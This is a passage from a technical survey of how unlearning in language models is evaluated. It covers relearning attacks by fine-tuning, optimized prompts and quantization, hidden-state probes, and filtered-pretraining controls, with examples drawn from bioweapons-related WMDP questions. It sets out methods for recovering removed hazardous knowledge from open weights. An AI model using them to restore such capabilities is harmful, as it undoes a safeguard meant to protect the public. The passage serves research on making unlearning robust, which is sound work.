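A string can have room for the answers without containing them. The attackers had tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, so they never gave it most of the answers directly. Feng and colleagues tried to show that injection does happen. They overtrained a small Llama model on the test questions, tuned a string on that model with seven questions, and put the string in front of questions to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never undergone unlearning. This is a good reason to distrust optimized prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from biology knowledge and how much from better test technique. A string tuned on the original model would have been a useful comparison.

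Fine-tuning can mislead testers in a similar way. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU existed, so it can't have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. Feng and colleagues trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about them, and it got significantly better at held-out questions. The questions must contain some pattern that gives away the right answers, perhaps in how the answers are written. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

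Results also depended heavily on format. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when the researchers scored the letters A to D, but not when they scored the text of the answers, especially after NPO. With an optimized string, one model scored 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could inject and report results in several formats.

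These objections are strongest against optimized prompts, fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and fine-tuning on other questions from a benchmark whose style gives away answers. The T and V split mostly avoids the concern about injected information, because nothing in T states a fact in V. Deeb and Roger also ran the right control for the birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, probably in part because they took the best of many training settings.

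They had no such control for the facts from pretraining, so giveaway patterns could have inflated those recovery rates, though a later result suggests that the effect is small. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on a filtered version of the biology questions, and one unlearned model scored only 26.4% on V after training on T. If T gave away the answers to V, that model should have learned them too, unless the unlearning had also made it worse at learning.

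The objection about format does apply to the T and V test, which scores only letters. A recovery rate of 88% therefore doesn't mean that a user would get 88% of the facts back in written answers, but it is still strong evidence that the weights hold information about those facts.

### Harmless data that restores forgotten facts

Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless and doesn't contain the unlearned material sometimes brings that material back, which researchers call benign relearning. A company could therefore undo unlearning by accident while customizing a model for an ordinary purpose.

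The BLUR benchmark paper attributed benign relearning to shared topics. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter seemed to restore more Harry Potter trivia than passages about wizards in general, and meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored the least. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison was flawed because the sets of passages differed in size, and a single pass through a larger set gives the model more training updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest score reached during training, most of the difference disappeared, and even the filler restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as the passages about Harry Potter.

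They then tested whether shared sentence structure matters more. They made a Llama 2 chat model forget ten TOFU authors, and checked for recovery with questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning data:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test

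After 50 steps of gradient ascent, extensive fine-tuning on questions about the same authors restored nothing, while fine-tuning on name questions about other people restored forgotten names within a few updates. The first result is striking because the questions about the same authors contain their names alongside facts such as their birthplaces, so the model only had to reverse associations in its fine-tuning data.

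Giveaway cues can't easily explain this result, because the researchers counted only exact full names, and nobody could work out "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from questions about a writer born in Taipei. The unlearning had apparently suppressed answers to a particular form of question, and training on that form lifted the suppression. Yoon, Hong and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning. In their experiments, this made relearning less effective, sped up forgetting and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

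Structural similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. It was measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, a crude measure that puts lorem ipsum about as close to Harry Potter trivia as English passages about Harry are. Deeb and Roger recovered facts with multiple-choice questions after unlearning them as plain prose, so a close match in form can't be necessary.

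### Rounding the weights

People often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring forgotten text back. Simple rounding involves no training or data, so it can't teach the model anything.

With $N$ bits for each weight $w$, the rounded weight is

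$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of a rounding step and the maximum is taken over a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With four bits the step is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change vanishes. With eight bits the step is about 1.6, the two values round to about 3.1 and 7.8, and the change survives.

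*QUAIL* (2026) makes the same point about changes smaller than half a step, which often leave a weight in the same rounding interval. Some small changes survive because they move a weight that is near a boundary across it. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, the chance of crossing a boundary is the size of the change divided by the step, or 20% for a change of 5 when the step is 25.

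Unlearning tends to change a model's weights very little, because developers train on a retain set and keep the learning rate low to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that popular unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B was originally trained at 0.0003. Most of the unlearned model's weights can therefore round to the same values as the original's.

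"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" tested whether rounding a model's weights brings back unlearned knowledge, using news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also tried to protect the knowledge meant to be kept, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference.

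The table gives some of the results for the novels. The match score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage follows the real text, and the retained score measures how well the model answers questions about related material it should still know. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Match, full precision | Match, four-bit | Retained, full precision | Retained, four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
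| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding didn't make the retrained control model reproduce the novels, so the text that came back in the unlearned models must still have been in their weights. In the first gradient ascent model, rounding also repaired much of the damage to retained knowledge, as it would if it had simply reversed the unlearning.

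Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates, restricted to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With NPO, this cut the match score after four-bit rounding from 66.0 to zero. With one version of gradient ascent, it also cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2, so this fix can do more harm than the problem it addresses. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting with its own unlearning method largely survived both eight-bit and four-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at four bits.

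Surviving quantization is fairly weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. It shows that the update was too large to round away, but a large update can still suppress knowledge without removing it.

### Broken models that look robust

Gradient ascent alone broke the model, which scored zero on retained knowledge. The model's match score was therefore also zero before and after rounding, so the method appears to pass the rounding test. Broken models can pass relearning tests for the same reason.

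In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning roughly restores a model's original performance, and irreversible if it doesn't. Irreversible forgetting is the goal only when the loss is limited to the forget set. They call it catastrophic if the model loses everything else too.

The experiment put Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, through 100 unlearning requests in a row, using scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. "Low" and "high" in the table are learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00003.

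| Method | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, low | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| NPO, high | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent, high | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the low learning rate, two models that had appeared completely ruined recovered fully. At the high rate, gradient ascent produced a model that never recovered on anything. That model would seem the most robust in the table to someone who looked only at the forget set. None of the paper's main results for Yi-6B show lasting forgetting limited to the forget set.

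Some of the recovered accuracy could be new learning, since the researchers often fine-tuned on the forget set itself. But in one gradient ascent model, after a single unlearning request, fine-tuning on the forget set also brought accuracy on the retain set back up from 54.0% to 65.2%. This suggests the fine-tuning mostly repaired the model.

A relearning test should report the model's general ability as well as its recall of the forgotten facts. It would also make sense to fine-tune the unlearned model on new facts, because a model that can't learn anything would also fail to relearn the forgotten ones.

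### Relearning that is only slow

Some developers use tamper-resistant training to make models resist fine-tuning. This makes slow relearning hard to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge and have to learn it from scratch, or it may still have the knowledge but resist the fine-tuning that would bring it back. Counting the steps until the knowledge returns can't distinguish these cases, and Deeb and Roger point out that testers usually have no baseline for how many steps to expect. A model that never saw the topic, such as one trained on filtered data, could provide one.

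They tried the T and V test on a model trained with RepNoise, a method that adds noise to the internal signals for harmful text so that fine-tuning has less information to use. They had to search more learning rates and training lengths than usual, but after fine-tuning, the model scored as well as the fine-tuned original. Another method, TAR, fails against attackers who train a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights, as its original paper had already shown. In a relearning test with one fixed setting, either method could have appeared to remove the knowledge.

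A recovery curve, which tracks accuracy as fine-tuning goes on, gives a better picture than a single score. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, plotted such curves for LOCUS, a method that looks for the parts of a model most responsible for a capability and confines its updates to a small share of the weights there. They fine-tuned a small add-on to each unlearned model for 100 steps, using 100 WMDP biology questions that they had set aside. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% before unlearning:

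| Method | Start | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

LOCUS appeared to hold up very well after 10 steps, but by step 100 the model had regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost, and its accuracy was still rising. Das and Roy themselves describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

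The delay offers some protection against attackers with little patience or computing power. But training a small add-on for 100 steps takes very little computation, so the delay does little to protect a model that anyone can download. Before the attack, both models already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so neither had fully lost the biology knowledge. Some of the later rise could be new learning, since the training questions came from the same subject and there was no comparison with a model that had never learned the material.

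### Changes that are harder to reverse

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to undo. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Over many passages, these lists vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly shifts the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that shift but much less of the change in the minor components.

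They derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the signals vary along direction $k$, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of a change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear, so it explains the pattern but shouldn't be trusted for exact predictions.

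Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the signals before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. It can be added to other methods, such as MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. MLP Breaking can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

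Xiao and colleagues used the T and V test. A fair comparison needs models that had forgotten about equally well before the attack, and these two pairs come close:

| Questions | Method | Before the attack | After training on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
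| Biology | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MCU lowered the accuracy after the attack by 0.7 points in one pair and 3.3 in the other. Both differences are smaller than the maximum uncertainty Deeb and Roger report for their own scores, which is 5.5 points with 157 test questions and two runs.

MCU looks much better in other comparisons. On cybersecurity questions, adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR cut the rise in accuracy during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7. But about half of that improvement comes from a higher starting accuracy, 25.9% instead of 20.2%. Because 20.2% is below chance, part of the larger rise may have happened just because the model stopped avoiding the right answers. Accuracy after relearning, which matters more, was 31.6% with MCU and 37.2% without it.

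The result from combining MLP Breaking and CIR is more impressive than the further gain from adding MCU. Biology accuracy stayed below 30% even after training on T, compared with 64.0% for the original model. The MMLU score barely moved from the original 65.1%, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop. This is far better than anything Deeb and Roger found for facts from pretraining, and reasonable evidence that much of the information is gone or at least very hard to recover by fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether quantization would bring it back.

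## Traces of forgotten knowledge in a model's internal states

A tester who has a model's weights can look for forgotten facts in its hidden states without changing the weights. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token, and the final hidden state determines the next token. If a model asked for Canada's capital writes "Toronto", but its hidden states at intermediate layers indicate "Ottawa", the weights probably still hold the fact.

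### Reading an answer the model doesn't give

A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's hidden states. In the version *LUMOS* (2026) describes, the tester runs each question through the model twice, once followed by a right answer and once by a wrong one, and records the hidden state at the last token. The tester then trains a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, keeps the layer where this works best, and checks how confidently the probe recognizes right answers to new questions.

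The logit lens needs no training. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies this step early, to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, and reads off the top token. *TULIP* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat t_\ell = \arg\max_{v}\,\big[W_U\,\phi(h_\ell)\big]_v,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the lens to compare edits at different depths. After an edit at layer 30, the forgotten answers were about as readable as before. Edits at layers 9 and 16 cut recall to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi.

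### The hidden-state leakage study

In September 2026, the group that proposed leak@k conjectured that existing unlearning methods suppress a model's outputs while its hidden states retain the knowledge (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*).

They first prove that a model's output can carry no information about an answer while its hidden state carries a lot. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the final hidden state shifts in a certain direction when the answer is Ottawa, and the last step turns this shift into one extra point for every token. The output probabilities stay the same, but the shift can still be read from the hidden state.

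The proof is less damning than it sounds, because it measures the hidden state's information about the answer across all questions, but measures the output's information once the question is known. Each question has its own answer, so a hidden state that only records which question the user asked would score well on the first measure, even in a model that never learned any of the answers.

In the experiments, the researchers trained a probe at each layer, a copy of the model's last step, to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states. They used 80% of the forget set for training and 20% for testing. They did this on TOFU, the WMDP biology questions and MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. In one example, an NPO model was asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. It answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

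On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the hidden states than from the output. On the news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the original wording, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it at several layers. RMU had looked good in earlier tests with linear probes that only picked multiple-choice answers. When the new probes generated free text about biology, RMU leaked substantially more than NPO, although its multiple-choice score was lower.

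The study doesn't report results for the same probes on a model that never learned the material. A random split would put about 16 of each TOFU author's 20 questions in the probe's training data, and the probe could learn a good deal about the author from those. It is also large for a probe, since the last step of the study's one-billion-parameter Llama model has about 260 million weights. The results show that the answers are easier to get from the hidden states than from the output, but not how much of each answer came from the model rather than the probe.

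Their remedy, PARS, trains probes at several layers during unlearning and penalizes the model for whatever they can read:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the total loss of the best probes $\phi^*$ over the chosen layers $L_p$. A high probe loss means the probes extract little information from those layers, so the objective subtracts $\mathcal{L}_p$ to push it up during training.

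PARS helped, though less than the paper's introduction claims. After relearning on the news articles, the overlap with the original text was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. This is a reduction of about 35%, not the 61% given in the introduction. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO had the same score after relearning. PARS also made the forgotten text extremely improbable. On a standard test for memorized text, where lower means less memorized, it scored −104.6, while the original model scored −1.8 and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3. A score that extreme could reveal what the model had forgotten.

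### What a successful probe needs for comparison

A probe may learn the answer from its own training data or work it out from the question. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for the first problem by training the same probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 80% on the real task and 75% on the random one has a selectivity of only five points, so most of its success could come from memorization.

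Random labels can't show whether a probe is inferring the answer from the question, because they break the connection between question and answer. To check for this, the tester needs to run the same probe on a model that was never trained on the forget data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that such a classifier's own predictions scored zero on the forget data, but a linear probe on its hidden states still did fairly well.

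*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports probe results for an image classifier with ten categories. When the classifier was retrained without one category, a probe recognized 45.1% of that category's pictures, compared with 98.2% for the original model. The probe had learned the missing category from its own training labels, with the help of general visual features. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, the probe recognized 46.0%. This is almost exactly the result from retraining, so it does not indicate a serious leak, even though guessing would give only 10%.

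Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used several controls when looking for memorized text, such as software licenses. They trained a probe to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases and tested it on a passage left out of the probe's training. As one control, they gave the probe two sets of unmemorized paraphrases, and it still told them apart about 70% of the time in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. The probe scored higher on memorized passages, but without this control, a score of 80% would have looked like strong evidence of memorization.

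They also trained a small model that had memorized nine secrets to imitate one that had never memorized them. The trained model stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe scored 0.922 on it and at most 0.661 on the model it imitated. A model that never memorized the secrets is the right comparison, and the result shows that a model can copy another's behavior without copying its internal states. But the trace may have little to do with recall. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe used from one layer of another model, the probe's advantage at that layer collapsed, but the model still recited the text.

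### An audit by information decomposition

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych compare a model's hidden states before and after unlearning, and they do include a retrained control. Let $Y$ record whether a piece of text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. The audit splits what the two together reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y; B, U) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I^{U}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap} + I_{\text{syn}}.$$

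- $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ is present only in the original model. The paper calls this unlearned knowledge.
- $I^{U}_{\text{uniq}}$ is present only in the unlearned model.
- $I_{\cap}$ is present in both, and is the residual knowledge.
- $I_{\text{syn}}$ appears only when someone reads the two models together.

To estimate the shared part, they train a linear probe on each model to recognize the forget set, and push the two probes to give the same predictions. These are some of the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits:

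| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the authors | Not reported | 0.002 |

The control is reassuring, but the other figures are not quite consistent. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to all the information about $Y$ in the original model's hidden states. That total can't depend on the unlearning method, yet it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so the estimates must be rough. RMU's low residual score is also surprising, since RMU treats forgotten text differently from other text, which ought to make the forget set easy to recognize.

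Residual knowledge predicted vulnerability to fine-tuning attacks. Across three model families, its correlation with the attacks' success was between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of memorization. But $Y$ is membership of the forget set, not the answer to a question. A model could recognize that a question concerns a forgotten author without knowing where the author was born. Any model that refuses questions about only some authors has to recognize those authors.

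### Why a failed probe doesn't show removal

A failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier couldn't read the property at that point in the model (*Excess Separability*, 2026). The clearest case is RMU, where the model distorts the hidden states of every token that follows a hazardous term in the prompt, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024). If RMU pushes all the forgotten text to a single point, the later layers can't distinguish one forgotten subject from another (*Forget What Comes Next*, 2026).

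A probe on those layers would find nothing, but the weights could still produce the knowledge if someone turned the switch off. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found this pattern in models unlearned with RMU-style methods. The logit lens mostly failed to reveal the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few relevant examples restored it. Fine-tuning on examples from one hazardous subject also restored knowledge of another, which those examples can't have taught. Deleting selected weights also restored the knowledge, even though deletion teaches the model nothing.

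LOCUS, which delayed relearning without preventing it, is a milder example. Das and Roy report that probes on the original Qwen3-8B reached over 76% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and about 68% after the baseline unlearning methods. With LOCUS, probe accuracy fell to 31.5% in the layers it edited, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the same model regained about three quarters of its lost accuracy in the relearning test, so the low probe accuracy doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

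Probe scores well below chance are also easy to misread, because they can mean that a trace remains with its sign reversed. Rupa and Andy's own unlearning method drove one probe's accuracy to zero. Flipping that probe's answers would make them all correct, so the trace was still there, but an auditor could mistake the score for complete erasure.

### Neurons that hide the answer

Some studies look for the suppression itself. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimate how much each neuron pushes a model towards or away from an answer:

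$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. Suppose one neuron has an influence of +0.3 on "Ottawa". Unlearning could reduce that influence to zero, or it could leave it alone and give another neuron an influence of −0.3. The model stops saying "Ottawa" either way, but in the second case anything that disrupts the new suppressor can bring the answer back. Yang, Kim and colleagues call such suppressors "spurious unlearning neurons".

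They unlearned facts about celebrities from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. With most methods, negative influence grew by much more than positive influence shrank. The suppressors appeared mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which tokens a model connects to each other. Results from the logit lens were similar. After gradient difference, the right answer ranked above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time in the later layers, compared with 50% by chance, so the model was suppressing the right answer.

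Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that keeps negative influence from growing. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested the rest:

| Method | Accuracy on the other forgotten facts |
|---|---|
| RMU | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% |
| NPO | 18.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% |

The test used only three-option questions that the model had answered wrongly after unlearning. A model that had lost the facts and was guessing afresh would get about a third of them right. The scores for RMU and gradient difference are therefore evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score below 33% may just mean that the model repeated its earlier wrong answers. Yang, Kim and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions revived forgotten facts, but no method scored above a third on Llama in that test.

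### Measuring the footprint of unlearning

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask where unlearning has changed a model, not whether an answer is still readable. Their main score, CoFi, starts from how sensitive the loss on a set of texts $\mathcal{C}$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \mathcal{C}}\,\big(\partial L(x)/\partial \theta_i\big)^2,$$

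where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$.

CoFi is the size of the change in this list of sensitivities, as a percentage of the list's original size. If a model had only two weights and their sensitivities changed from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), CoFi would be 10%, because the original list, treated as a vector, has length 5 and the change has length 0.5.

TRIAGE calculates the shift for the forget set, for neighboring material the model should keep, and for general text. If all three shifts are tiny, unlearning has done almost nothing. If the shift for general text is about as large as the other two, that indicates general damage. Otherwise, TRIAGE checks whether the shift is larger for the forget set than for the neighboring material. Here is one method from each class, for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. DPO is the preference-training method from which NPO derives.

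| Method | Forget set | Neighboring material | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | No effect |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partly targeted |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | Mostly collateral |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | Generally destructive |

The middle two classes would look alike in a test that compared only the forget set with general text. But a change in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge was lost. DPO's accuracy on neighboring subjects fell by only 6.6%, and across the 12 methods, the structural and behavioral measures of targeting were essentially uncorrelated. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a shift could come from removal, suppression or rerouting.

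They also ran a relearning test on 11 of the unlearned models. Models whose internal states had shifted more on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030), so a large shift was, if anything, a sign that the knowledge would come back.

The correlation is based on only eleven models, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Much of it probably comes from three models that had barely changed or forgotten anything, and so had little to regain. TRIAGE is more useful for spotting broken models. The three models it classed as generally destructive regained at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for robust forgetting, but their large shift on general text shows the damage.

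### Whether a silent trace counts as knowledge

It is hard to establish that a trace never affects behavior. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways to express each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of them. The models quickly stopped producing the other half. But when the dropped forms appeared in a prompt, the models could still use them to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Similarly, a model that never names Ottawa as Canada's capital might still use that fact to make sense of a story about Ottawa's mayor.

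If a trace really has no effect on the model's outputs, whether it matters depends on the unlearning target. A model that only has to behave like one that lacks the knowledge can keep the trace. Under the stricter version of this target, based on comparing the model's weights with those of retrained models, the trace matters only if retrained models lack it. A model that must be unable to produce the knowledge can also keep the trace, as long as nobody outside the company can read its hidden states.

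Internal traces matter for resistance to recovery, because an attacker with the weights can attach a probe. The risk depends on how much the attacker must already know. A probe trained on other countries' capitals that outputs "Ottawa" for Canada is a working attack, but one that needs "Ottawa" in its training data gives the attacker nothing new. Deeb and Roger's zero-information standard is stricter and counts any trace of the answer, even one that no known probe can read. A trace that shows only that a fact was in the forget set wouldn't help anyone find the capital of Canada. But if the forget set consists of a clinic's HIV patients, showing that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

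## Comparison with models that never learned the topic

Many of the results so far are hard to interpret because nobody ran the same test on a model that had never learned the material. Researchers can rarely build such a model for a single deletion request, but they can build one for a topic. They can filter the topic out of the pretraining data, teach invented facts to one model but not another, or design a model so that they can switch off what it learned from a given source.

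*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines a model that never learned the topic as one trained on the original data after removing everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Such a model must lack more knowledge than the retrained reference, which can still learn the WHO's founding date from an encyclopedia after a newspaper article containing it is removed from the training data.

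If the unlearned model has an ability that the ignorant model lacks, Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the forgotten data still influences the unlearned model. Unlearning also shouldn't suppress any ability that the ignorant model has.

Invented facts, such as those about the fictional writers in TOFU, provide the cleanest control because no overlooked training document can mention them. But they may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, as Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests. For real topics, researchers have to filter relevant documents out of the training data.

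### Filtering a topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on bioweapons-related biology and some without it. To build a blocklist, they had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the project.

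More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. In the less strict version of the filter, a small classifier checked the rest and restored some of them. The strictest version discarded every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. Even with the classifier, filtering increased computation by less than 1%. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of text used in training.

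The usual WMDP biology questions are a poor test of ignorance, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. For one test, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For a second test, they scored the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the options. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
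|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered model scored at chance on one test but ten points above chance on the other. It might have learned something from documents that the filter missed, or worked out some answers from ordinary biology. It might also have used shortcuts that remained after the questions were cleaned, and two other results make this quite likely. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the scores often went up. When they searched for changes to the models' internal signals that would produce right answers, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the scores for separate answers did not. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily conclude that hidden knowledge had returned.

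Researchers at Anthropic got a weaker effect from filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the original model's margin above chance, which was only 8.7 points. The filtered model kept two thirds of that margin, so it would be a poor substitute for a model that never learned the topic.

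### What ignorance looks like

Models that never learned a topic often give fluent, false answers about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens, so a passage about farming could lose its mention of salmonella and keep the rest. The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked ordinary health questions, one model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Some answers broke down into repetition, even though these models had not gone through unlearning, so nonsense about a topic isn't always damage from unlearning.

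Other guesses are partly right. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained without some of TOFU's fictional authors what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. In the benchmark, he is a civil engineer. The model's top answers included a videographer, a massage therapist and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". The profession is wrong, but Taiwan is a good guess from the name.

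A model that never learned a topic can also have internal representations that distinguish text about that topic from other text. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens, and the probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. If a probe can still detect a topic after unlearning, that is therefore weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

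The clearest difference between ignorant and unlearned models is how fast they learn the topic. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did:

| Model | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens |
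| Trained without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |

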